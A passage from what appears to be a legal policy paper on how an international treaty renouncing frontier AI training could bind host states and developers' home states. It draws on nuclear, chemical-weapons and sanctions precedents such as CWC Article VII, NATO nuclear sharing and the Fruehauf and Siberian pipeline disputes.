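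The wording of Article IV fits the softer view better because it requires states to take measures. An AI clause modeled on it would therefore probably impose a duty of due diligence. This is uncertain because Dahlitz found that no court had tested these clauses, and a new treaty should not leave the question to a court.

### West Germany's promise of 1954

A promise can also name a territory and still leave much open. In October 1954, as West Germany prepared to join NATO and the Western European Union, Chancellor Konrad Adenauer declared that his country would not manufacture atomic, chemical or biological weapons "in its territory". The other members attached the declaration to the union's founding treaty.

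The declaration covered only the making of weapons, so it did not forbid West Germany to receive or possess them. It also did not forbid the United States to bring its own weapons into the country, as the United States did from the mid-1950s. Because the promise applied only to West German territory, West Germany could make or help to make atomic weapons elsewhere without violating the declaration's wording.

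The last possibility soon became practical. In November 1957 the defense ministers of France, Italy and West Germany (Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Paolo Emilio Taviani and Franz Josef Strauss) signed a secret agreement on joint arms research and production, including military uses of nuclear energy. In April 1958 they agreed to share the cost of a uranium enrichment plant at Pierrelatte in southern France, with France and West Germany each paying 45 percent and Italy 10 percent. Charles de Gaulle, who returned to power in June, ended the nuclear cooperation before it produced anything.

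Historians still disagree about how far the three governments meant to go and whether West Germany would ever have received a weapon. An enrichment plant can also produce fuel for civilian use. Whatever the governments planned, West Germany's promise covered manufacture on German soil, so putting money into a plant at Pierrelatte, in France, did not conflict with it.

The declaration is less clear about whether West Germany had to stop private companies from making the weapons on its territory. Read literally, the Federal Republic promised only that it would not manufacture them. But most West German arms makers were private companies, and the Western European Union set up an agency whose inspectors could visit production plants. The promise would have meant little if a company could have made the weapons instead, so it was probably meant to cover private manufacture in West Germany, including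 by foreign companies. A verb such as "prevent" would have made this clearer.

A state that promised "not to train frontier models in its territory" would have both problems. Its government could pay for a training run in the Gulf, and could argue that a foreign company's run on its territory was not its own. West Germany closed the gap on manufacturing nuclear weapons abroad when it joined the NPT in 1975, because Article II has no territorial limit. The 1990 treaty on German unification also renounced their manufacture, possession and control without mentioning territory.

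### Foreign owners under the host's inspections

Germany hosts a uranium enrichment plant, at Gronau, that is largely foreign-owned and could in principle make material for a bomb. Its operator, Urenco, grew out of a treaty that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany signed at Almelo in 1970 to collaborate on enriching uranium with centrifuges. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of the company, and two German utilities own the rest. Urenco also has plants at Almelo in the Netherlands and Capenhurst in England.

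Two-thirds of the Gronau plant therefore belongs to foreign governments, one of which has nuclear weapons. The IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear authority, still apply full safeguards to the uranium there because Germany is a non-nuclear-weapon state. They do the same at Almelo because the Netherlands is also a non-nuclear-weapon state.

Capenhurst has the same group of owners and uses the same basic technology as Gronau, but its host, Britain, is a nuclear-weapon state. Britain accepts IAEA inspection under a voluntary agreement that lets it withdraw material for reasons of national security. The inspection terms at the two plants differ because of their hosts' status, not because of who owns Urenco.

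For AI, this is good evidence that states can accept a rule that ignores ownership. Under a similar rule, if the UAE renounced frontier training, it would have to open the Stargate campus to inspectors even though OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Neither company could refuse on the ground that the United States had renounced nothing. This is weaker evidence that states would accept a duty to stop foreign firms' work altogether, because Germany and the Netherlands allow enrichment for power stations and so have to keep a lawful activity at Gronau and Almelo within limits. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a host that lets a foreign company answer users' queries on a cluster but checks that no one trains a frontier model there.

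Safeguards on uranium also do little to protect knowledge. In the 1970s the engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor on Urenco's centrifuges, copied designs and took them to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons program. Measuring every gram of uranium at Urenco's Almelo plant would not reveal such copying, just as counting chips would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights or training methods and taken them abroad.

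### Research that a government does not pay for

After inspectors uncovered Iraq's secret weapons program in 1991, the IAEA wanted information about more than declared uranium. Under its Model Additional Protocol of 1997, which states adopt as a supplement to their safeguards agreements, the agency also seeks information about nuclear fuel cycle research that uses no nuclear material. The protocol sets different rules for government and private research.

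If a state funds, specifically authorizes or controls research on any part of the nuclear fuel cycle, or someone carries it out on the state's behalf, the state must describe the research to the IAEA and give its location. This applies "anywhere", so a government cannot avoid reporting by putting its laboratory abroad. For private research, the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to report, and only on work inside its borders that involves enrichment, reprocessing spent fuel or certain dangerous wastes.

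Even in one of the most intrusive arms control systems, then, states accepted a lighter duty for private research on their own soil. Governments may not know what every company is studying, so a firm duty to report would put them in breach for failing to report research they did not know about. These clauses require only information and do not ban any research, so they do not show that a host state may ignore a forbidden activity once it knows of one.

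The split would suit AI because large training runs need big clusters, which inspectors can look for as they do nuclear material. The treaty can apply the full duty to every run above the limit, public or private. Research without a large run, such as work on a new training method, could come under a lighter duty to report. Much of what Google DeepMind's staff do in London might come under this lighter duty if the chips are in the United States.

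A government could also move private research into the stricter category by licensing it. If Britain specifically authorized a project, it would have to report the project as fully as if it had funded the work. This gives officials a reason to avoid licensing, so an AI treaty would be better if it required the same report whether or not the government had issued a license.

### American weapons in allied countries

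Nuclear sharing is the strongest evidence that a state may allow on its territory what it has itself renounced. As Hood describes, the United States stations nuclear weapons in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, all of which renounced such weapons under the NPT. American forces keep custody of the weapons in peacetime. Allied crews train to use them and, under NATO policy, could receive authority to do so in a war.

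NATO governments say this is lawful because the United States keeps control of the weapons, and a transfer requires a change of control as well as location. Many other parties argue that moving a weapon into another country is already a transfer, and that training allied crews and planning the weapon's use with allies give the host a share of control.

Hood finds that the words support both readings. A dictionary defines "transfer" both as conveying something from one place to another and as handing over possession or control of it. The drafting history does not settle which meaning was intended, partly because the Americans looked for wording vague enough to satisfy Moscow and protect NATO's arrangements.

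The United States explained its reading to its allies, and to the Soviet Union in April 1967, but did not publish it until eight days after the treaty opened for signature, when 56 states had already signed. A Swedish diplomat said in 1999 that Sweden had signed without knowing of it. But India complained during the talks that the text did not seem to deal with stationing at all, so at least one government outside NATO had noticed the gap.

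Later practice has not produced agreement. The parties' first review conference declared in 1975 that everyone had faithfully observed Articles I and II, while both superpowers were openly keeping nuclear weapons in allied countries. But Yugoslavia said the declaration did not reflect the positions taken at the conference, and other governments have objected to nuclear sharing ever since. Russia called NATO's arrangements a "blatant violation" in 2015. In 2023 it announced that it was placing its own weapons in Belarus, which President Putin justified by pointing to what the United States had done for decades.

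NATO's reading of the text is probably the stronger one on stationing alone. Article II has no clause about territory, and the final treaty left out the Latin American proposal to add one. Hood concludes only that these two articles cannot settle the question, but she thinks one part of NATO's position fails. The United States has maintained that the treaty would no longer apply in a war, so allied forces could then take control of the weapons. Nothing in the text supports this, and in 1985 the parties agreed on the aim of preventing proliferation "under any circumstances".

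A state that hosts foreign AI developers could use the NATO argument. Britain might say that it had renounced frontier models, that the London laboratory's model belonged to Google, and that letting Google train it gave Britain neither the model nor control over it. Under a promise based on Article II, this would be a respectable defense. It would be weaker if British officials could use the model or direct its training. A British government institute already has priority access to the laboratory's models. That access falls short of control, but a right to use the model for government work would look more like acquiring it.

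The comparison is limited because the allied countries store finished weapons that the United States made elsewhere, whereas a host that allows a frontier training run lets a foreigner make the forbidden thing on its soil. The dispute over stationing does not show that the NPT's parties would accept that. The precedent also does not support a host under a treaty like Tlatelolco or Semipalatinsk, which expressly addresses foreign weapons in the territory.

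### Wording that would oblige a host to act

A clause like this would require a host state to stop a foreign laboratory from training above the agreed limit: "Each party shall prohibit and prevent any training run above the agreed limit, by any person, in its territory or in any other place under its jurisdiction or control."

"Prohibit" requires a law, and "prevent" requires the state to enforce it. "By any person" closes the gap in the Bangkok treaty because it covers foreign companies, whether or not a foreign government backs them. Naming the training run itself avoids the gap that the Rarotonga treaty left between stationing and manufacture. The treaty should also cover any part of a run whose total exceeds the limit. Otherwise, a developer could split the run among several host states and keep each state's share below the limit.

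The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons reaches the same result in another way. It first bans certain acts by states, then obliges each party to prevent and suppress those acts "by persons or on territory under its jurisdiction or control". Because of the first "or", territory is enough by itself. If an AI treaty used the same wording, Malaysia's duty would cover a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia, without any finding about which state controls the company.

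Negotiators would still have to choose between due diligence and a guarantee. Adding "all reasonable measures" to the clause would require only due diligence and would probably make it easier for states with many foreign data centers to sign, but a guarantee would give hosts a stronger reason to inspect. A reasonable compromise would require due diligence in finding runs but impose a firm duty to halt any run above the limit once the host knows of it.

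With this wording, Britain would have to stop Google DeepMind from training above the limit on chips in Britain, and the UAE, if it renounced such training, would have to stop OpenAI from doing it near Abu Dhabi. Either host would need an express exception in the treaty to keep a foreign developer. If it relied instead on an understanding with a few allies, as the United States did in 1968, the other parties could still call the arrangement a breach.

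## Must a renouncing state control its own firms when they train abroad?

If a renouncing state only has to stop training on its own territory, its companies remain free to train elsewhere. In the Gulf case, the company only has to rent a cluster in a country that has not renounced training. Britain would have a similar problem with Google DeepMind if, as seems likely, the laboratory trains mainly on chips in the United States.

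General international law does little to fill this gap. The usual starting point is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. According to their commentary, human rights law does not generally require states to regulate what their companies do abroad. Nor does it generally forbid them to, provided they have a recognized basis for jurisdiction, such as the company's incorporation there. The principles recommend that governments do more about companies they own or support, for example with export credits.

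Some UN bodies want a stricter rule. In 2017 the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights wrote that states must take steps to prevent abuses abroad by companies they can control. But its comments are not binding, and training a model is not in itself a human rights abuse. A duty to stop companies from training abroad would therefore probably have to come from a treaty.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 is the best precedent for such a treaty. Its drafters had to decide what a state owes the other parties when its citizens or companies help make chemical weapons in a country outside the convention. The obligations they set cover a state's citizens but not its companies.

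### People and companies under Article VII

Article I of the CWC forbids states to develop, produce, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons. Article VII(1) requires each state to apply the same prohibitions to "natural persons" (human beings) and "legal persons" (companies and other organizations with legal rights of their own), though the state's duty depends on where they act.

| Article VII(1) | What the state must do | Where | Whose acts |
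|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Prohibit the activity, with criminal or similar penalties | Its territory and other places under its jurisdiction | People and companies of any nationality |
| (b) | Not permit the activity | Any place under its control | Anyone's |
| (c) | Extend its penal law to the activity | Anywhere | People who have its nationality |

Subparagraph (a) is the ordinary host-state duty, with a few additions. In *Jurisdiction over Private Extra-Territorial Activities under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, an Italian paper written during the negotiations, Gestri (1991) interprets "places under its jurisdiction" as including private ships and aircraft that carry the state's flag. If an AI treaty copied the wording, it would cover a data center on a ship registered in the renouncing state, wherever the ship was.

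Subparagraph (b) deals with places that a state controls in fact, such as a military base abroad. Sims (2003), in *The Importance of National Implementing Legislation for the Chemical Weapons Convention*, argues that "not permit" is as strict as the duty to "prohibit and prevent" in the Biological Weapons Convention. Even on that reading, (b) would not help much in the Gulf case, because the company's home government does not control the place where the rented chips are, even though the company controls the chips.

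That leaves (c), the only part that applies to people in another state's territory. It covers natural persons and does not mention companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, told its members in *Compliance with Article VII* (1998) that the duty concerns natural persons "as distinct from legal persons".

Suppose an AI treaty used the same three clauses, and the company in the Gulf case sent fifty engineers to run its cluster, ten of them citizens of the renouncing state. The renouncing state would have to make the work a crime for those ten. It would have no express duty to prohibit the other forty or the company from doing it. The company could send the ten home, hire replacements and continue the work.

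The gap is somewhat smaller than this suggests, because (a) still applies to whatever the company does at home. If its board approves the run at home, or its head office sends the money and the code, those acts take place on the renouncing state's territory. Whether the treaty prohibits them depends on whether its definition of a training run includes them and, if not, on whether it bans assistance.

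A government that wanted a wider duty could also point to the opening words of Article VII(1), which require each party to adopt "the necessary measures" to carry out the convention. The words "in particular" introduce the three subparagraphs, so the list is not complete. This argument is reasonable but not very strong, because the drafters mentioned legal persons in (a) and left them out of (c), which is hard to explain as an oversight.

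### Helping "anyone"

Article I(1)(d) of the CWC bars parties from assisting, encouraging or inducing "anyone", in any way, to do what the convention forbids its parties to do. "Anyone" includes companies and governments, including those of states that never joined. A party that gave a chemical firm an export credit for a chemical weapons plant in a non-party state would break this rule, even though the firm was private and the plant was abroad.

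The same words in an AI treaty would stop a renouncing state from subsidizing or insuring its company's training run in the Gulf, or from lending government researchers to it. They would probably not require the state to intervene in a run it had not helped, since assisting someone normally means doing something for them.

Article I(1)(d) also affects companies. It prohibits states from assisting in banned activities, and Article VII requires each state to impose the same prohibition on people and companies on its territory. The model law that the OPCW circulated does this by forbidding any person to assist anyone in a banned activity. Under such a law, a company could not lawfully design a foreign weapons plant from its office at home. This may be the most useful part of the CWC for AI, because a developer's managers and money often stay in the home state even when its chips are abroad.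 The law would still not cover a company that moved the whole operation abroad and staffed it with foreigners.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) leaves a gap when one non-nuclear state helps another make a bomb. Article I forbids only the five nuclear-weapon states to give such help, and Article II forbids non-nuclear members to receive it but not to give it. If the recipient belongs to the treaty, it breaks Article II. If it does not belong, neither state has violated the text of either article.

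This issue arose in practice in 1975, when West Germany agreed to supply enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which stayed outside the NPT until 1998. The two governments described the deal as civilian and accepted international safeguards. Article III of the NPT partly closes the gap by requiring safeguards on exports of nuclear material and specialized equipment, but it does not cover money or general expertise. The other parties could also argue that a state which helps build a bomb defeats the treaty's purpose, though they would have a much easier case under a clause like the CWC's.

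An AI treaty in which every party renounced frontier training would have an especially large loophole if it copied only Article II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Article I of that treaty bars nuclear-weapon states from helping non-nuclear-weapon states acquire nuclear weapons, but the AI treaty would have no equivalent group of parties to bind. A renouncing government could pay for a non-party's training run and say that it had trained nothing itself.

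UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires states to adopt laws that forbid non-state actors to make weapons of mass destruction, or to assist or finance their making. It does not specify how far abroad these laws must reach. The *Commentary to the Draft Convention*, which accompanies a proposed treaty from the Harvard Sussex Program on chemical and biological weapons, notes that the resolution has no provisions on jurisdiction. It also argues that the resolution adds little to the existing obligations of states that belong to the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions.

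The resolution's exception for anyone acting under a state's lawful authority would also be a problem in an AI treaty. A company with a Gulf government's license to train could rely on that exception, so the rule would fail when the host country welcomed the training, which is the case the home state most needed it to cover.

### Rabta and OTRAG

The CWC's negotiators had a recent example of companies helping a foreign state build a chemical weapons plant. In late 1988 American officials told the press that West German companies were helping Libya build one at Rabta. The main supplier was Imhausen-Chemie, a firm in southwestern Germany, whose paperwork described a pharmaceutical plant in Hong Kong. Some shipments passed through Belgium, which had almost no controls on goods in transit.

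In Zanders and Remacle's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1991), a volume of conference papers, Joachim Badelt recounts that Chancellor Helmut Kohl first complained that Washington had no legal evidence, but within days his cabinet in Bonn was promising tougher laws. Jean Pascal Zanders adds a possible reason Bonn was slow to act. West German intelligence had believed for more than five years that Libya had a different chemical weapons plant, with German equipment, and had withdrawn that assessment only in October 1988. A home state may have the power to punish its firms but be unsure what they are doing abroad.

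The most novel proposal in the West German cabinet's plan of February 1989 was to prosecute Germans who helped make chemical or biological weapons, whether they acted in Germany or abroad. The plan set prison terms of two to fifteen years. It exempted dealings with other NATO countries, so a German could help the American chemical weapons program but not Iraq's.

Industry objected that the law would create uncertainty and put German exporters at a disadvantage. Members of the governing parties then asked for several changes, including an end to the punishment of Germans for acts abroad. The justice minister answered with an opinion of more than ninety pages supporting the government's draft. In March 1990 the two sides compromised and cut the minimum sentence to one year, which courts could suspend.

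The law of November 1990 kept this reach abroad. According to Dahlitz, it heavily punishes exporters who promote the making of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons anywhere, whether on purpose or through gross negligence. It applies to Germans abroad even if local law allows what they do. But its criminal penalties apply only to people, because German law fines companies rather than convicting them of crimes. West Germany therefore went about as far as the CWC did.

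A court in Mannheim had already sentenced the head of Imhausen-Chemie to five years in prison in June 1990, for illegal exports and tax evasion. The older laws applied because goods had left Germany and taxes were due there. An AI developer that rents chips in the Gulf might not ship anything, so a state that relied on customs checks and export licenses could easily miss it.

The rocket company OTRAG had raised the same problem a decade earlier, though its case was less clear-cut. Lutz Kayser, a West German engineer, founded it in 1975 to launch satellites cheaply on bundles of simple, identical rocket modules. Private investors, many of them attracted by tax write-offs, paid for most of the work. The company leased a huge test range in Zaire, now the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and launched its first rocket there in 1977.

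The Soviet Union and some of Zaire's neighbors accused West Germany of using the company to develop military missiles. West Germany had also promised in 1954 not to make long-range missiles, but only "in its territory". Critics therefore had reason to suspect that the African test range was a way around the promise, though nobody has shown that it was. The company insisted that its aims were civilian, and its test flights never came close to orbit.

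President Mobutu of Zaire ended the arrangement in 1979 under foreign pressure. OTRAG moved to Libya, where it launched rockets from a desert site in 1981. This also alarmed Western governments, and OTRAG left under renewed pressure.

Zaire, the host state, closed the range, and West Germany contributed only indirectly, through diplomacy. The company found another host within two years and continued the program. A developer that lost its cluster in one Gulf state could do the same, probably faster, because it could copy its code and partly trained model to the next site. Only its home state would have authority over the company wherever it moved.

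### Why the drafters left companies out

While the talks were still under way, *Long Arms and Chemical Arms*, a long law review article by the American lawyer David Koplow (1990), examined the draft convention's reach across borders. Governments had argued for decades about whether a state was allowed to regulate business abroad, but now, as Gestri points out, they had to decide how far a state should be obliged to do so.

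The 1990 draft contained nothing about nationals abroad. A working paper on the consultations reported general agreement that states should control everyone on their territory, but delegations differed on how far they were "able and/or willing" to punish their people and companies for acts elsewhere. The 1991 draft added the provision that became Article VII(1)(c), which covered only natural persons.

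Gestri attributes the reluctance mostly to trade disputes. The United States had repeatedly tried to apply its embargoes to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and its allies had protested each time. Governments that had opposed these attempts did not want to sign a treaty that seemed to accept such jurisdiction, even for chemical weapons.

The word "able" suggests another reason, though this is an inference. Article VII calls for penal legislation, and in many countries at the time only a human being could commit a crime. A duty to punish companies for acts abroad would have forced those countries to change their criminal law. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because subparagraph (a) applies to companies at home, and the OPCW accepts administrative penalties as well as criminal ones.

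Dahlitz, writing a year after Gestri, thinks earlier arms control treaties were vague about private acts abroad partly on purpose. Governments wanted the treaties to work, but general international law gave them no clear rules to build on. She also thinks it would be absurd to hold a state responsible for events it has no legal means to influence, so she would extend the state's legal powers along with its duty. A home state can fine a company, withdraw its benefits or strike it off the register without acting on another country's territory.

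Covering individuals still helps, because a company can only act through people, and its directors may care more about prison than about a fine that the shareholders pay. The Dutch businessman Frans van Anraat supplied chemicals that Iraq used to make poison gas in the 1980s. According to a letter from the OPCW (2014) to the United Nations, a court in The Hague sentenced him to fifteen years in 2005 for complicity in war crimes. The higher Dutch courts upheld the conviction.

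However, a frontier training run depends on a company more than a chemical deal does. Van Anraat was a trader with chemicals to sell. No single engineer has the money, contracts or legal right to a large cluster, and a developer can replace most of its engineers. A law that threatened only individuals would make a run harder to staff, but the company could keep the chips and the model.

Prosecutors would also struggle to get custody of people who stayed in the host country. The OPCW notes that a state often gives legal help only if the act is also a crime under its own law. Helping to make chemical weapons is now a crime in most countries, but training a large model would be legal in a Gulf state that had not renounced it, and that state would have little reason to extradite an engineer for doing so.

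The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 repeats the omission. Its Article III requires each party to prohibit nuclear explosions by people and companies on its territory or anywhere under its control. Elsewhere, a party need only prohibit them by "natural persons possessing its nationality". The treaty has never entered into force, but the repetition shows that the limit had become standard language. The limit hardly matters for nuclear tests, as no company is likely to explode a bomb abroad on its own account. It would matter more if AI negotiators copied the phrase, because companies do nearly all the work in their field.

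### How many states have passed the laws

Even the limited duty in (c) has been slow to take effect. In November 1998, a year and a half after the CWC entered into force, only 40 of its 119 parties had told the OPCW what laws they had made. Of the laws that the OPCW's lawyers had reviewed, 26 looked comprehensive and 18 applied to nationals abroad.

Sims called the position in 2003 "unacceptable". By then 82 parties had reported, but only 42 had laws that covered all the main areas. The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2012) reports that the number of parties with laws that applied to their nationals abroad had risen to 116, or 62 percent, by July 2012.

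Progress since then has been slow. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) counts 132 of 193 parties with laws that fully meet this duty and 9 with laws that partly do. The other 52, more than a quarter, have reported no such law 28 years after the convention took effect. Governments reported the recent figures themselves, and only 136 replied to the latest request. The figures do not show whether anyone has enforced the laws.

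The OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024) lists 153 parties that fully ban chemical weapons at home and 131 that fully extend their penal law to nationals abroad. Many of the states missing from the second group are small and have no chemical weapons law of any kind, but some have a domestic ban and haven't extended it to their nationals abroad. Bahrain and Ecuador, for instance, had reported every basic measure on the OPCW's list except that extension.

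None of these figures covers companies abroad. The OPCW credits a country if its law reaches natural persons, because the convention requires nothing more, and it does not record which countries go further. An AI treaty with a duty to control companies would need its own reporting rules. It would probably also need a deadline for passing the required laws, because if a few parties took twenty years, developers could incorporate there while they waited.

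### Making the duty cover companies

Gestri noticed the omission while there was still time to correct it, and warned that companies could get around the convention by working in third states. Western-owned companies in India and other developing countries had reportedly already sold large amounts of chemical weapons material to Iraq and other states in the Middle East.

Gestri's remedy was a clause requiring each party to prohibit all companies incorporated under its laws from doing, anywhere, what the convention forbids. He thought this should raise no special objection, because incorporation is the standard test of a company's nationality. The duty would cover a company's foreign branches, which are legally part of it. He left open whether it should also cover foreign subsidiaries, because they are separate companies with their own nationality.

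The negotiators did not adopt the clause, but at least one state adopted the same rule on its own. Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies abroad to British nationals and to bodies incorporated in the United Kingdom. Parliament could apply the same wording to training runs. Google DeepMind, a British company, would then commit an offense under British law if it trained above the limit in Virginia. Britain could prosecute it in London without asking the American authorities for anything, although the American government might well object.

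Economic sanctions are better evidence that states will accept such a duty by treaty or binding decision. The Security Council's embargoes on Southern Rhodesia, Iraq and Yugoslavia required every state to stop certain dealings "by their nationals or from their territories", in the words of the Yugoslav resolution. Several governments interpreted "nationals" to include companies. Dahlitz records that Britain's 1990 order on Iraq covered bodies incorporated under British law, and that the American order covered the foreign branches of American companies.

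France did not go as far and left out the foreign branches and subsidiaries of its banks. Switzerland had earlier defended Swiss-registered companies' dealings with Southern Rhodesia by arguing that a state may apply its law only on its own territory. The UN's chief lawyer replied in 1973 that a state may regulate its nationals and companies abroad as long as it enforces the penalties at home. That reply fits the *Lotus* judgment and is the better view. But the embargoes relied on the Security Council's power to bind all states, and an AI treaty would not bind all states unless the Council backed it.

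Space law goes further still. Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for "national activities" in space, including those of private companies, and requires states to authorize and continuously supervise them. If a company put a data center into orbit, as several now hope to, its home state might already have a duty to supervise the data center, though not to prevent AI training there.

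In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, states agreed to supervise their private companies' activities in space. That promise was easy to make because almost no private company could reach space at the time. Governments would find a similar promise about AI harder to make because many AI companies are already large and politically powerful. Controlling a company that trains abroad might also intrude on the host state's authority, a problem that doesn't arise in space because there is no host state.

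The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons may avoid the problem without naming companies. It requires each party to prevent banned activities by "persons" under its jurisdiction, as well as on its territory. The treaty does not limit "persons" to human beings, and a company is under the jurisdiction of the state that incorporated it. On a natural reading, then, a party must prevent banned activities by its companies wherever they act. A government that disliked this result could reply that a company working abroad is under the host state's jurisdiction instead. An AI treaty would therefore do better to name companies expressly.

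If it did, the renouncing state in the Gulf case would need a law that forbade its companies to carry out a run above the limit anywhere, or to help anyone else with one, and some way to learn about such runs. Dahlitz suggests that national laws should oblige companies to tell the authorities about breaches they learn of. For AI, the home state could require its developers to report any large cluster they rent abroad before they use it, so that the regulator could act while the run could still be stopped.

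## Whose company is a subsidiary such as Google DeepMind?

The developer in the Gulf case is a single company renting chips abroad, so a law that covers every company incorporated in the renouncing state would apply to it. But most large AI developers are groups of companies, and the company that trains a model can have a different nationality from the one that owns it.

A foreign branch is legally part of its parent, so if Google LLC trained a model through a London branch, an American ban on training could cover the branch. A subsidiary is harder to cover because, under the usual rule from the Barcelona Traction case, it has the nationality of the country where it is registered, even if a foreign parent holds every share.

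DeepMind's founders registered it as an English company in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, a research group based in California, and called the combined laboratory Google DeepMind. The laboratory therefore spans more than one company. If researchers in London designed a model but Google LLC trained it, a British ban on training by British companies might not cover the training. For simplicity, this section assumes that the English company does the training.

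### Four tests of a company's home

Incorporation is the simplest test because anyone can look it up in a public register. The real-seat test depends on where a company's managers actually run it. In *Epelbaum v. Société Shell Berre* (1972), a French case about a foreign group's subsidiary, the criteria were the company's seat and its center of operations and management, all in France. An ownership test depends on who holds the shares, and a control test depends on who can direct the company's decisions, whether through votes, board seats or a contract.

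| Test | Google DeepMind's English company | A Chinese developer's Singapore subsidiary |
|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | Britain | Singapore |
| Real seat | Probably Britain, if managers in London make the main decisions | Singapore if managers there run it, China if they carry out decisions made in Beijing |
| Ownership | United States, through Google's parent company, Alphabet | Often China, but sometimes the Cayman Islands or no single state |
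| Control | United States | Usually China |

The Cayman Islands appear in the table because the top companies of ByteDance and Alibaba are incorporated there. A regulator who assigned either group's Singapore subsidiary to the place where its top company is incorporated would therefore assign it to the Cayman Islands, which have no frontier developers, rather than to China. Looking at the final shareholders might not identify China either, since ByteDance has said that global investors own about 60 percent of it.

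An ownership test can also assign a company to a state whose nationals have no real control over it. Corcoran's *The Trading with the Enemy Act*, an article on American rules of 1969 and their effect in Canada, gives the example of the Canadian aluminum company Alcan. Americans held more than half of its shares, but the holdings were widely scattered. Corcoran thought the American rules might still treat Alcan as American-owned.

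The control test comes closest to what a renunciation requires, because it identifies who could order a training run to stop. It is also the hardest test for outsiders to apply. A shareholder with 40 percent may control a company if nobody else has a large stake, and a contract that gives someone outside the company the final decision may not be public.

### Fruehauf's trailers for China

Governments have disagreed about these tests mainly because of American trade embargoes. From 1950 the United States banned nearly all trade with China, and it applied the ban to foreign companies that Americans "owned or controlled". The ban affected Canada badly because Americans owned much of its industry. In one well-known case, it blocked the sale of 1,000 Canadian vehicles to China.

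The most famous dispute reached a French court in 1965. Quimbee's case summary, *Fruehauf Corp. v. Massardy*, explains that the French truck maker Berliet had ordered trailers and other equipment for export to China from Fruehauf-France, a French company owned mostly by American shareholders. The US government ordered the parent company in Detroit to stop the sale, and the parent passed the order to Fruehauf-France. Both companies faced penalties if the sale went ahead.

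Three French directors of Fruehauf-France went to court, which put an administrator in temporary charge of the company to carry out the contract. The Court of Appeal of Paris upheld the appointment. The American authorities then dropped the matter, as Gestri recounts in the paper on the chemical weapons talks.

The French judges relied on the interests of the French company, which would have owed heavy damages if it broke the contract and might have had to dismiss more than 600 workers. They did not need to decide how far American law could reach. The case shows that a host state can keep a foreign-owned company operating by taking its management away from the foreign owner, but it is weaker evidence of what international law requires.

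Appointing an administrator would be less effective for an AI laboratory. An administrator could deliver the trailers because the factory and its workers were in France. If the United States renounced frontier AI and Britain did not, a British court could put an administrator in charge of DeepMind's English company. But if DeepMind trains mainly in the United States, as seems likely, the administrator would control few of the chips.

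### The Siberian pipeline

The dispute became much larger in 1982. After Poland's government imposed martial law, President Ronald Reagan barred American companies from supplying a pipeline that would carry Soviet gas to Western Europe. On June 22 the administration extended the ban to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to any other foreign company that used American parts or technology.

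The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, protested in August that this was unlawful. It argued that the subsidiaries were not American under the Barcelona Traction rule, which it said reflected a general principle and applied beyond diplomatic protection. It also complained that the United States was enlisting companies with mainly European ties in its trade policy toward the Soviet Union.

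Britain and France forbade companies on their territory to comply, including subsidiaries of American companies. Several companies shipped their equipment, and the United States cut them off from American exports in response.

A Dutch court ruled on the nationality question in *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (1982). Sensor, a Dutch subsidiary of the American company Geosource, had refused to deliver equipment for the pipeline because of the American ban. The court ordered it to deliver. It held that Sensor was Dutch because it was organized under Dutch law and had its registered office and real center of administration in the Netherlands. The court also rejected two other grounds for American jurisdiction, threats to US security and effects in US territory.

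Sensor was incorporated in the Netherlands and had its real seat there, so the Dutch court did not have to choose between the two tests. The case would have been harder if managers in Texas had run Sensor day to day. A Singapore subsidiary that takes all its instructions from Beijing would raise the question the court left open, which is whether incorporation or real seat determines a company's nationality.

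Reagan lifted the restrictions in November 1982, but the two sides never agreed on the law. The United States argued that exempting subsidiaries would allow evasion. A parent company chooses a subsidiary's directors, funds it and takes its profits, so a ban that doesn't cover subsidiaries lets the parent do abroad what the law forbids at home. Such a ban also favors large groups over companies with no foreign subsidiary. Gestri saw the same danger in the chemical weapons treaty, where treating subsidiaries as strictly separate from their parents could frustrate the treaty's aim.

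The Europeans replied that a subsidiary operates under the laws of the country where it is established, employs people there and affects that country's economy. If its owner's government can regulate it directly, the local government loses some control over its trade policy, and the company may face conflicting orders. Europe has the stronger legal case on direct regulation, since even close American allies repeatedly protested against it. But the American worry about evasion is sound, and an AI treaty that ignored it would be easy to get around.

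The Europeans have also sometimes looked past a company's place of incorporation. In 1972, before Britain joined the European Community, the European Court of Justice upheld a fine on the British chemical company ICI for fixing dye prices. The Court treated ICI and its subsidiaries inside the Community as one business. Sweden's 1979 ban on investment in South Africa covered the foreign subsidiaries of Swedish companies, and Denmark adopted similar rules.

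### Cuba, Iran and laws against compliance

American rules on Cuba have applied to foreign subsidiaries of American companies since 1963. In the 1970s and 1980s Washington gave many of these subsidiaries licenses to trade with Cuba, but Congress stopped this in 1992. Canada and Britain responded by ordering companies on their territory not to comply. In 1997 Walmart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pajamas off its shelves to satisfy American law, then put them back after the Canadian government began to investigate.

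President Jimmy Carter's 1979 freeze on Iranian assets covered deposits at the foreign subsidiaries of American banks. This led to lawsuits in Britain and France, but the United States and Iran settled the wider dispute in 1981, before the courts had ruled on jurisdiction.

Congress took a more careful approach in 2012. It barred foreign companies that Americans own or control from dealing with Iran, but placed the civil penalties on the American parent. Under these rules, a parent owns or controls a foreign company if it holds more than half the shares, has a majority on the board, or otherwise controls the company's actions, policies or personnel decisions. Google would meet more than one of these tests for DeepMind's English company.

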